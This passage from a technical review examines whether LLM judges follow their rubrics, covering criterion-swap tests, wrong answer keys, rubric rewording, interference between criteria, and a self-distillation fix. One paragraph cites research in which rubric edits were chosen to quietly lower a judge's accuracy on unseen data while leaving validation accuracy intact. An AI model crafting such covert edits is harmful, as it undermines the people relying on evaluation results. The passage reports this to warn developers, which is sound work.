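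A language model would have been a poor substitute for the annotators. In an earlier version of the study, a model had to confirm that each edit made the claim overreach. It rejected all 12 edits that strengthened a claim, and each response noted the change but described it as unimportant. Filtering with that model would have kept only the edits that a model can already detect, making the judges look more responsive than they are. Human filtering has a milder form of this effect because it keeps the edits that people find clear, and a judge's R could be even lower on subtler ones.

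Researchers can leave the text unchanged and reverse the criterion, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) does, but then someone has to check the edited criterion instead of an edited text.

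## Experiments that change the criterion or its wording

Researchers could test whether a judge responds to a change of criterion by using SummEval's two summaries of the manhole story, one fluent but inaccurate and the other accurate but garbled. The judge should choose the first when asked which is more fluent, and the second when asked which agrees better with the article. If it chooses the same summary both times, it has failed to follow at least one of the criteria.

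In a criterion-swap test, the researcher keeps the same two texts and replaces the criterion with one that favours the other text. Length and formatting can't explain a change in the verdict, because neither has changed. But the researcher needs pairs in which each text is surely better on one of the two criteria. Passing on one pair is weak evidence, because a model that guesses at random will get both verdicts right a quarter of the time.

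Experiments can also make smaller changes to a criterion. Rewording it without changing its meaning should not affect the verdict. The effects of adding detail are the hardest to interpret, although this is the easiest change to make.

### From no criterion to a full rubric

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) measured how much judges gain from more detailed instructions. They combined eight datasets of human-rated text, including news summaries, stories, conversations and solutions to reasoning problems. The ratings covered 34 criteria, such as fluency, empathy and logical correctness.

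Each judge scored the texts from 1 to 5 under three prompts. The first asked only about the quality of the response. The second named the criterion without defining it. The third, the full rubric, added a definition and a description of every score. For the logicality of a story, for example, a 1 meant that the story was "full of absurd things" and a 5 that it agreed completely with common sense. The researchers averaged 20 answers to get each score, then calculated the Pearson correlation between these scores and the human ratings. They also tried perplexity, a measure that uses no instructions.

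| Judge | Quality in general | Name of criterion | Full rubric | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

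The correlation between human ratings and those of GPT-4 Turbo, now an outdated model, rose by 0.054 when the prompt named the criterion, and by only 0.001 more when it added the definition and the scale. Most of the model's agreement with people didn't depend on the prompt naming the criterion. Human ratings of different criteria tend to be correlated, so a general impression of quality predicts all of them fairly well.

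Some effects were larger than the averages suggest. On two collections of stories, whose criteria include empathy and surprise, giving the full rubric instead of only the criterion's name raised the average correlation from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. On SummEval it raised the correlation only from 0.369 to 0.376. Hu and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-3.5 seemed to need definitions mainly for criteria with unusual names. But the full rubric lowered GPT-4 Turbo's correlation for groundedness, one of the criteria for conversations, from 0.365 to 0.318.

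### A measure that never receives the criterion

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words) that follows a task description t, the usual formula is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | t, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. If it gives every token 1/100, the perplexity is 100. Smooth, conventional prose tends to have a low perplexity.

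The calculation of perplexity doesn't include a criterion, so a text has the same perplexity whether researchers compare it with human ratings of fluency or of relevance. Perplexity still correlated better with human ratings than prompting did on criteria concerned with how the content is presented, with an average of 0.51 against 0.44. For fluency, the correlation was 0.430 for perplexity and about 0.31 for each of the three prompts. Even for Prometheus 2, a specialised judge, perplexity matched human ratings more closely than the scores the model gave with a full rubric.

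Perplexity isn't a good judge in general. It was nearly useless for groundedness, where its correlation with ratings was between 0.007 and 0.108 for the four open models in that comparison. Some of its successes also look doubtful. For example, it correlated perfectly with human ratings of harmlessness, which is hard to believe unless very few texts had such ratings.

The comparison shows that a number can agree with human ratings of a criterion even if the criterion played no part in producing it. The full rubric may have hardly helped GPT-4 Turbo because the model had already learned in training what people usually mean by "coherence", so the definition added nothing. Or the model may have made little use of the definition and scored the texts on general polish. Murugadoss and colleagues favour the first explanation, but both predict that the full rubric would make little difference. Separating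 them requires a criterion that leads to a different answer from the one the judge would otherwise give.

### Two true biographies and a rubric

*When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, an undated manuscript by Uyar, an independent researcher, describes a test of this kind. It covers only two open models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both released in 2024. The results are weak evidence about current judges, but the design is useful.

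Each item consists of two texts and four versions of a criterion: a base version, two paraphrases that should leave the judge's choice unchanged, and a reversed version that should change it. In the harder of two test sets, the texts are true two-sentence biographies of the same person, built from the public database Wikidata. They share one fact about the person's occupation and differ in one other, such as an award or a field of work, and the criterion states which of the differing facts carries more weight. For example, one biography of Loretta Graziano Breuning gives her field of work as happiness, and the other gives it as management. The base criterion gives more weight to happiness, and the reversed criterion gives more weight to management. Because the texts are so similar, the judge has hardly any reason apart from the criterion to prefer either.

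The easier set has questions with two possible answers and an official answer key. In the reversed version, the key names the other answer.

Uyar presented the texts in both orders and read off the probability that the model gave to the labels "A" and "B", without having it write an answer. The score for a text c is the average over the two orders:

S(c) = ½ [log p(label of c, first order) + log p(label of c, second order)]

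The text with the higher score counts as the judge's choice, and a tie counts as an error. The table gives the results for 600 items in each set.

| Test and judge | Base version correct | All four correct | Reversed version correct, when base was | Both paraphrases correct, when base was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys, Qwen | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Answer keys, Llama | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
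| Biographies, Qwen | 0.783 | 0.498 | 0.740 | 0.896 |
| Biographies, Llama | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.429 | 0.775 |

Tested only on the base version, Qwen would score 78% on the biographies, but it got all four versions right for only half of the items. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because four correct answers are harder to get than one. If Qwen had an independent 78.3% chance of getting each version right, it would get all four right only 38% of the time.

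The figures for the reversed rubric are easier to interpret. A judge that ignored the rubric would choose the same text both times and score 0, while a judge that always followed it would score 1. Qwen scored 0.740, so it usually followed the rubric. Llama scored 0.429, which is lower than expected from guessing, so its 73% accuracy on the base version is very misleading. Both models did better on the paraphrases than on the reversal, which suggests that responding too little to changes in meaning was a bigger weakness than responding too much to changes in wording.

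The judges often relied on the order of the texts instead. Llama's choice changed with the order for 94% of the rubric versions and Qwen's for 29%. Uyar examined 50 failures by each model and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to order effects. Another 15 of Qwen's were plain failures to apply the rubric. Order doesn't fully explain Qwen's failures. Among the items where order made no difference, the gap between its base accuracy and its accuracy on all four versions was still 0.217, compared with 0.285 overall.

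A judge that prefers whichever text comes first will fail a criterion-swap test, even though it hasn't replaced fluency with accuracy or any other feature of the writing. Llama 3.2 Vision named the first essay four times in a row in the grading test, so its answers were ambiguous in the same way. A researcher has to vary the order of the texts as well as the criterion to tell a preference for the first text from a switch to another criterion.

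### Answer keys that contradict what the judge knows

Uyar's models made few mistakes with answer keys, but *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), which the manuscript cites, found a much more serious problem with their use. Its 13 judges received deliberately wrong answer keys and had to mark an answer correct if it agreed with the key, so changing the key reversed the right verdict for the same answer.

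The researchers used several kinds of wrong keys, including plausible and random replacements. If the original key to a question about goalkeepers was Gianluigi Buffon, a plausible replacement was Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. A random replacement was another person's name from the same dataset, possibly someone with no connection to football. The researchers had a model write a full-sentence answer to match each key, and human annotators reviewed the results. Whichever key was used, the answer written to match it was right and the other was wrong.

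The table shows the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, before and after the change of key.

| Judge | Random wrong key | Plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

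A judge that ignored the wrong key and graded purely on its own knowledge would score 0%, because it would accept the true answer and reject the one that matched the key. A judge that rejected both answers would score 50%. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when the answer matched the wrong key, so GPT-4o seems often to have required an answer to be true as well as to match the key. That is closer to an off-criterion score shift than to complete criterion substitution. Llama 3.3 70B came closer to substitution. It scored only 36.2%, so it must have accepted the true answer in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have rejected it.

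Further tests support the explanation that the judges' own knowledge interfered. When a replacement key matched an answer the judge would have given, nearly all of the loss in accuracy disappeared, so the judges could evidently do the task when it didn't contradict what they had learned. Accuracy fell more when the wrong key named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. It fell only slightly on questions about facts that change quickly, where a model has less reason to rely on its memory.

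A random key can be absurd, so a grader might reasonably take it for a clerical error. Lee and colleagues answer that the instructions defined a correct answer as one that matches the key. The plausible keys avoid most of the absurdity, but GPT-4o still lost 22 points with them on SciQ. The newest model they tested, GPT-5, did much better, losing no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Size alone didn't help, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

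### Reversing the answer or the criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) has two tests that are easy to confuse. Both use HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and have Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, as the judge.

One test keeps the criterion the same and changes the response. Another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdicts differed in the expected direction for only 37.7% of 493 pairs. They differed in the wrong direction for 17.8% and were the same for the remaining 44.4%. Random verdicts would differ in the expected direction for about 25% of pairs and in the wrong direction for another 25%, so this judge did only somewhat better than guessing. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand but still mention badly constructed responses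 from Mistral-7B and ambiguous criteria as possible causes.

In the other test, a criterion swap, the researchers used Mistral-7B to reverse the meaning of the criterion in 1,000 conversations with responses from a Gemma model and a Llama model, and left the responses unchanged. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's. These figures are weaker evidence against the judge than the 37.7%, even though they look worse, because the judge marked the response as violating both the original criterion and its reverse in 82.4% of the Gemma cases and 64.7% of the Llama cases.

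A judge can be correct to say that a response violates both a criterion and its reverse. Suppose one criterion requires a response to name the right starting dose of a drug, and the reversed one requires it to name a wrong dose. A response that doesn't mention a dose violates both. The researchers checked by hand that each new criterion reversed the meaning of the old one, but this doesn't guarantee that every response satisfies one of the two. Uyar's biographies avoid the problem because the judge has to choose between two texts, and one of them always fits the rubric better.

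The paper also reports that a classifier trained only on the criteria, without seeing any responses, predicted the judge's verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this is expected, since most responses will fail a criterion that demands an obscure detail, whatever the judge does. The researchers ran the reversal tests because difficulty could explain the classifier's success, but with so many double violations, the criterion swap doesn't settle whether it does.

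A judge can apply a negated criterion correctly and still report the wrong verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found an example while checking their judges before an experiment. A HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does not ask the user for more information, and the response they tested only asked for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response asked follow-up questions and should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, which gave only a score, also passed it. A researcher who looked only at Haiku's verdict could mistake this error for a failure to follow the criterion. Reversing criteria by adding "not" will tend to create more cases like this.

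### Rewording a criterion

Han and Kim's main experiment, the most recent evidence on wording, used Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as judges. On SummEval, they divided each criterion into clauses and identified those on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these clauses to make them clearer, without seeing any human ratings. As a control, it also rewrote the same number of other clauses in a separate version of the rubric.

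The table shows how closely the judges agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha) and how closely their average score agreed with the experts (Kendall's tau). Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Original, rewritten once | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| Original, divided into clauses | 0.556 | 0.480 |
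| Disputed clauses clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Clarifying the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another but not with the experts. Their agreement with the experts fell from 0.501 to 0.494, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On two other datasets, of medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, the same procedure had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

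Han and Kim's result adds to the older one for GPT-4 Turbo by showing that the new wording did affect the judges' scores, since the judges agreed with one another more. Agreement with experts alone might have suggested that the details of a rubric affect current judges no more than its title does. The new wording seems to have given the judges a common interpretation, though not necessarily the experts'. The experts had rated the summaries under the original definitions, so a judge that followed a revised definition exactly could agree with them less.

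Rewording a rubric can also have effects that a developer won't notice. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits can leave a judge's accuracy intact on the data used to validate the rubric, yet lower its accuracy on other data by up to 27.9 percentage points. The paper is evidently a version of Ding, Pang and colleagues' study *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026). The 27.9-point drop is a worst case, because the researchers selected edits that would lower accuracy. When they had a model rewrite the rubric without feedback on the results, accuracy rose or fell by a few points. Han and Kim's single rewrite of the original rubric changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on all three datasets. Ordinary rewording therefore seems fairly safe on average, but a developer still has to check the new rubric on the kind of text it will be used for.

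### Telling the judge what to ignore

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-3.5 not to stray from the criterion had little effect, even when the criterion's definition said what to disregard. A user who notices a judge straying will probably try the same kind of instruction.

Uyar compared a standard prompt with a strict one that put more emphasis on following the criterion exactly. With the answer keys, where both models already did well, the strict prompt removed most or all of the remaining errors. On the biographies, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.783 to 0.863 on the base version and from 0.498 to 0.670 on all four versions. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.727 to 0.577 on the base version and from 0.217 to 0.132 on all four. With the strict prompt, Llama chose the first text 99.4% of the time, so the prompt apparently strengthened its preference for the first position without making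 it follow the rubric.

Lee and colleagues came closer to testing an instruction to set a particular consideration aside. They tried several prompts on GPT-4o, including more direct instructions to grade by the answer key. The figures are the percentage points of accuracy GPT-4o lost when the key was wrong.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | SciQ, random key | SciQ, plausible key | PopQA, random key | PopQA, plausible key |
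|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| More direct instructions | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |

The direct instructions removed about a third of the loss with random keys but very little of the loss with plausible ones. Asking the model to reason first nearly eliminated the loss with plausible keys on PopQA, which consists largely of questions about people, but made the loss with random keys much larger on SciQ. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning gave the model more opportunity to fall back on its own knowledge when the key was absurd. Yet GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, both trained to reason before they answer, were the most reliable judges in the earlier table. Reasoning learned in training may work differently from reasoning requested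 in a prompt, though the models also differ in other ways.

An instruction to ignore something can also make a judge ignore too much. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the warning against deferring to earlier reviews made the judge ignore many correct notes as well as false ones. Similarly, a judge told to ignore factual errors when rating coherence might overlook contradictions within a summary, which are a coherence problem under many definitions.

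These experiments concern answer keys, rubrics and other reviewers' opinions, so their results may not hold for the more common request to ignore a text's length or formatting. A judge has stored knowledge of chemistry, but no similar knowledge that long answers are right. An instruction to ignore length might therefore be easier to follow, although it might be harder if a preference for long answers affects the judge's whole impression of a text.

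### Rubrics that contain a second criterion

Sometimes the unwanted criterion is in the rubric itself. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) give an example in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, their study of how altering a language model's internal state changes its answers. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100, with a prompt from *Persona Vectors* (2025), a study of character traits in language models.

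The prompt told the judge to focus solely on coherence, but it reserved a score of 100 for an answer that "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". It then said that the judge shouldn't consider whether the answer was correct, and that a completely incorrect answer could still get 100. An answer that clearly explains an invented scientific theory can't get 100 under the description of the top score, but the instruction below it forbids taking off points for the invention. The phrase "other signs of confusion" suggests that "hallucinations" may have been meant to cover only incoherent rambling, but the word usually refers to invented facts, and the judge could reasonably take it that way.

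The contradiction was a particular problem for this study because hallucination was one of the traits the researchers wanted to change. Making a model invent more facts could have lowered its coherence scores even if its answers were just as clear.

Razdan and Balamurugan found the contradiction and wrote a new rubric that defines coherence as readable language and connected ideas and excludes factual accuracy. They rescored 960 answers with it, and 872 received the top score. This doesn't show how much the old wording affected the scores, because they also changed the judge from Gemini to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the two may differ in strictness. Scoring the same answers with one judge under both rubrics would isolate the effect of the wording.

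Contradictions like this are easy to miss because they tend to be in the descriptions of individual scores, while the criterion's name and definition look fine. They are most likely at the top level, since it's natural to describe a perfect score by describing a good text, which has many virtues besides the one being rated. *PReMISE*'s check for self-contradictory rubrics might detect the problem in the coherence scale. It would be less likely to detect one in a fluency scale whose top level requires accurate sentences, because that scale doesn't contradict itself. A judge that lowered the fluency score for a factual error would then be following its instructions, but a user who had read only the word "fluency" would think it had ignored them.

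## Judging one criterion at a time or several at once

The coherence scale in Razdan and Balamurugan's study accidentally included a second criterion, but most rubrics include several by design. A user can get a verdict on each criterion in two ways. In separate judging, the judge receives the text and one criterion per call, with nothing carried over from earlier calls. In joint judging, it receives the text and the whole rubric and returns all the verdicts in one reply.

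Criteria can affect one another in joint judging because everything in the prompt and in the model's reply so far can influence the next token it writes. Suppose a judge starts with the consistency of the manhole summary, writes that the summary garbles the incident, and gives it a 2. The model still reads that criticism when it rates fluency. Even the first verdict may be influenced by the other criteria, because the prompt lists them all. Separate judging removes both influences, but the model has to read the text again for every criterion. *Autorubric*, the software with the CANNOT_ASSESS option, judges criteria separately by default.

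### How often the other criteria change a verdict

Researchers at Peking University and Tencent measured the effect in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026). They use "rubric" for a single criterion, so rubric interference is a change in the verdict on one criterion caused by the other criteria in the prompt. A judge without interference would satisfy

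M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

where M(c, R)[r] is its verdict on criterion r for conversation c when the prompt contains the set of criteria R, and R′ is any other set that includes r. The conversation never changes, so a different verdict can't be due to the text. The researchers defined four ways of changing the set:

- expansion, from one criterion to the whole set
- subsetting, which compares a small set with a larger one that contains it
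- reordering the same criteria
- noise injection, which adds criteria written for unrelated conversations

The researchers tested four open models on three datasets. HealthBench's criteria are yes-or-no, and they used at most ten per conversation. ResearchQA has up to eight criteria for answers to scientific questions, scored from 0 to 4. FLASK has three fixed criteria for general instructions, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows how often separate and joint judging gave the same verdict, before and after the training described below.

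| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.4% → 91.4% | 72.0% → 81.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 76.8% → 90.0% | 72.2% → 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% | 70.1% → 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 60.9% → 72.2% |

Before training, judging several criteria at once changed between 11% and 39% of the verdicts. The researchers emphasise that Qwen3-32B gave fully matching verdicts for only 36% of the HealthBench conversations. That figure is low largely because of the number of criteria. If each of ten verdicts has an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten will stay the same only 30% of the time.

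When Qwen3-32B judged two HealthBench criteria in the same prompt, 89.5% of its verdicts matched those it gave when judging each criterion separately. With eight criteria, 88.4% matched, so two criteria were enough to cause most of the interference. On ResearchQA, the average difference between the model's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

Interference between criteria can also push scores apart, whereas a halo effect would make them more alike. In one FLASK example, a chatbot filled in a blank in a sentence about business ethics with a plausible but imprecise term. Qwen3-14B gave the answer 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability when it judged each criterion separately, and 4, 2 and 4 when it judged them together. In its separate explanation, it wrote that the concept was accurate but the answer lacked a citation.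 In its joint explanation, it wrote that the answer offered no factual evidence at all.

It's also unclear how much the content of the other criteria matters. Reordering keeps the same criteria in the prompt, and the criteria added as noise are irrelevant to the conversation. Yet on ResearchQA, Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched 74.0% of the time after reordering and 72.6% after noise was added, close to the 72.0% for expansion. Some of the interference may therefore be a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt, in which case any change would alter borderline verdicts.

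The researchers rule out random variation because repeated runs with different random seeds gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. But they also say all their evaluations used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. Reruns would then be nearly identical even if the judge had been close to giving a different verdict.

### Training a joint judge to match its separate verdicts

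The researchers then trained the judges to reason in joint mode as they do in separate mode, without any human labels. They call the method Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, or SARA. It is a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model being trained, called the student, judges a conversation on all the criteria at once, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each.
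2. A program cuts this reply into one analysis per criterion and sets aside the verdicts and formatting.
3. The copy, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. At every token, it calculates how probable each possible next token is.
4. The training adjusts the student so that its own probabilities, calculated with all the criteria in the prompt, move closer to the teacher's.

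If the other criteria made the phrase "does not provide any" more probable than in separate judging, this adjustment would make it less probable. The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from replies it has just written rather than from a fixed set of examples.

The quantity that training reduces is

L = L_distill + 0.4 × L_preserve

L_distill is the average difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities over the tokens of the analyses. L_preserve is a similar average over the verdicts and formatting, except that the teacher, like the student, sees all the criteria. The training can therefore bring joint verdicts closer to separate ones only indirectly, by correcting the analyses. Without L_preserve, the student soon lost the ability to produce the required format.

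After each step, the teacher's parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's. This slow change keeps the target stable. The researchers also shuffled the criteria at every step and sometimes added irrelevant ones to expose the student to many kinds of interference.

Agreement rose in 11 of the 12 cells of the table, most of all on ResearchQA, where the share of answers on which all of Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched went from 22% to 59%. The exception was Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, which gained nothing. Qwen3-14B also improved on HealthBench and FLASK after training only on ResearchQA, so it had learned more than how to handle one dataset's criteria. In a sample of ten answers, each analysis paid less attention to the analyses of other criteria after training. (Attention here is a measure of how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text.)

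Ordinary fine-tuning on the separate verdicts, joined into one reply, made Qwen3-14B slightly more consistent on ResearchQA than SARA did (90.9% against 90.0%). It also changed the model's separate verdicts more. They matched those of the untrained model 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% after SARA.

Greater consistency is an improvement only if the separate verdicts are better, and the evidence for that is mixed. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with GPT-4.1's on HealthBench. Before training, the two larger Qwen models agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when they judged criteria separately, but Qwen3-8B agreed with it more often when it judged them jointly (77.3%, compared with 72.9% separately). After training, Qwen3-8B's joint agreement fell to 73.1%, although the researchers describe agreement as preserved or improved. GPT-4.1 can be wrong, so the drop doesn't prove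 that Qwen3-8B got worse. The researchers acknowledge that a related criterion may sometimes supply useful context, and their method removes helpful and harmful influences alike.

The training also reduces the number of tokens saved by joint judging, because the trained models write longer analyses. Qwen3-8B's average reply on HealthBench grew from 405 to 611 tokens. The training is less effective for models that reason at length before they answer, since their reasoning often mixes several criteria in one paragraph. When Qwen3-14B reasoned at length first, its agreement on ResearchQA rose only from 76.5% to 81.7%.

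### Criteria entanglement

In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied what they call criteria entanglement, where a judge with several criteria tends to give similar scores on all of them, even when the text is weaker on some. They regard this as a halo effect and as one of several biases that rubrics and reference answers can introduce.

The test used a language model to edit role-play dialogues and creative writing. For the dialogues, its instructions were to improve only the quality of the storyline, by removing repetition, smoothing transitions and fixing contradictions. It had to keep more than 90% of the wording and leave three other criteria alone, including how well the characters matched their profiles. An edit counted as a success if the judge's score rose by at least 10 points for a dialogue or 0.5 points for a piece of writing. The table also gives the success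 rate for unedited texts, which presumably reflects chance differences between two scorings.

| Judge | Dialogues, unedited | Dialogues, edited | Writing, unedited | Writing, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 9% | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 17% | 15% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | 15% | 7% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B | 15% | 28% | 19% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 21% | 8% | 34% |

The edits raised scores more often in creative writing, by 14 to 26 percentage points over the unedited texts. In both tasks, the largest increase was for one of the two models trained to reason before they answer, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-V3 had a larger increase than DeepSeek-R1 for dialogues.

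These rates are weak evidence of entanglement. They are the shares of edited texts whose score rose past a threshold, and the success formula uses one score per text rather than one per criterion. Less repetition and fewer contradictions make a dialogue better, so an edit could count as a success even if the judge raised only the storyline score. To show entanglement, the researchers would have to report how much the scores on the three protected criteria rose.

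Li and colleagues attribute the lower rates for dialogues to the dialogue rubric, which treats each criterion independently and has the judge deduct points for specific flaws, while the writing rubric is more holistic. That explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in their texts, scales and thresholds, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to judging the criteria separately.

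### Recent commercial judges

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has a cleaner comparison and much newer judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their makers' cheaper ranges. Each judged 1,021 texts from seven benchmarks with human ratings, making 5,003 combinations of text and criterion. The judges did this once with a separate call for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single call. The wording of the criteria and the order of the answer options were the same both times.

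The researchers also repeated the joint calls unchanged for 106 of the texts to see how many verdicts would differ anyway. The third column of the table shows how many more verdicts differed between the two procedures than between the two identical joint runs. It covers only those 106 texts, so it isn't exactly the difference between the first two columns.

| Judge | Verdicts that differed between separate and joint judging | Verdicts that differed between identical joint runs | Excess, in percentage points | Cost of separate judging relative to joint |
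|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 | 1.23 times |

Almost a quarter of Luna's verdicts changed under joint judging, but based on the repeated runs, more than half of those changes could have occurred anyway. All three excesses are statistically significant, so the procedure probably does make a difference, but a modest one. Even that may be an overestimate, because the joint runs took place eight days after the separate ones, under model names that don't specify a version, and one of the companies could have updated its model in between.

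Separate judging didn't bring the verdicts closer to the human ratings overall. Across nine groups of texts and three judges, accuracy differed significantly in only four of the 27 comparisons. Joint judging was more accurate in two, both on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. It raised the share of scores that exactly matched the human level from 14.1% to 20.0% for Luna and from 29.8% to 35.9% for Gemini. In the other two, joint judging lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Luna on answers to questions from Reddit and by 4.5 points for Gemini on chatbot replies. When the researchers left out ELLIPSE and combined the other groups, no judge did significantly better with either procedure.

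The gains on ELLIPSE don't mean that the judges distinguished the criteria better in joint mode. Luna scored the essays far too low in both modes, but joint judging reduced the average gap from 1.28 levels to 1.05, which could raise accuracy by itself. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. If the raters scored all the traits of an essay together, a halo effect may also have made their ratings of those traits more alike, and a judge with the same fault would agree with them better.

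Judging criteria separately took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together but cost at most 1.82 times as much. Most of the cost comes from the judges' output, and under either procedure they have to reason about each criterion and explain each verdict. Two of the providers also charged less for the instructions that every request repeats. The extra cost grows slowly with the length of the rubric. For dialogues with ten criteria each, Gemini's separate calls cost 2.47 times as much as its joint ones. DeepSeek's ratio is less reliable because an intermediary routed its requests to different suppliers in the two runs. At DeepSeek's list prices, separate judging would have cost 1.56 times as much.

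### Dividing a rubric into smaller criteria

Some developers go further and split a broad criterion into smaller ones before the judge sees it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this for RAND, an American research organisation. They compared five ways of having a language model grade open-ended answers:

- single rubric, which gives the model one rubric and asks for a score
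- metaprompting, in which a model first refines the rubric
- list of items, for answers with itemised criteria
- criteria decomposition, which breaks the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria
- DSPy, software that optimises the prompt automatically

The answers came from four benchmarks with expert grades, covering argumentative essays, two kinds of biology task, and attempts to get harmful answers out of chatbots. The single rubric did best, reducing the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than the simpler methods, and Dev and colleagues conclude that more structure doesn't necessarily make grading more accurate.

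This result is only indirect evidence about separate judging. Decomposition changes the criteria, while separate judging changes only how many the model is given at once. The graders in the RAND study also had to produce one score for each answer, and a method that judges every small criterion correctly can still give a bad total if it weights them badly or omits something the experts valued. The comparison gives users good reason to start with a single rubric when they need only an overall grade, but it is of little help in determining whether a fluency score reflects fluency.

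Huynh and colleagues (2026) found some support for separate calls when they studied how changes to a rubric affect agreement between people and language models on essay scoring and on how well answers follow instructions. According to Han and Kim, separate calls for each criterion tended to improve agreement, as did representative examples and added context, while more complex rubrics reduced it, which is consistent with RAND's finding. Han and Kim give only the direction of these effects, so their size can't be compared with the near-zero difference for Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek.

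### What separate calls leave in place

Separate judging removes the influence of the other listed criteria and of any earlier verdicts on them, but other features of the text and what the model learned in training about good writing can still affect the verdict. A judge given only one criterion can still apply others that aren't in its prompt, as GPT-3.5 did when it lowered grammaticality scores for false facts. Comparing separate with joint verdicts won't reveal this, because a judge that counts factual errors against fluency in both modes will look consistent. Gemini's small excess of 3.5 points therefore shows that the other listed criteria had little effect on its verdicts, but not that its verdicts depended only on the criterion it was judging.

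Separate judging can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues gave judges role-play dialogues with up to 20 known flaws, each tied to a specific criterion. When the judges considered several criteria at once, they found no more than about 15 flaws, however many there were. Considering one criterion at a time removed that limit, but the judges then reported one or two flaws even in dialogues that had none. A judge looking for a fluency flaw in a text that has none may well pick a feature outside the criterion.

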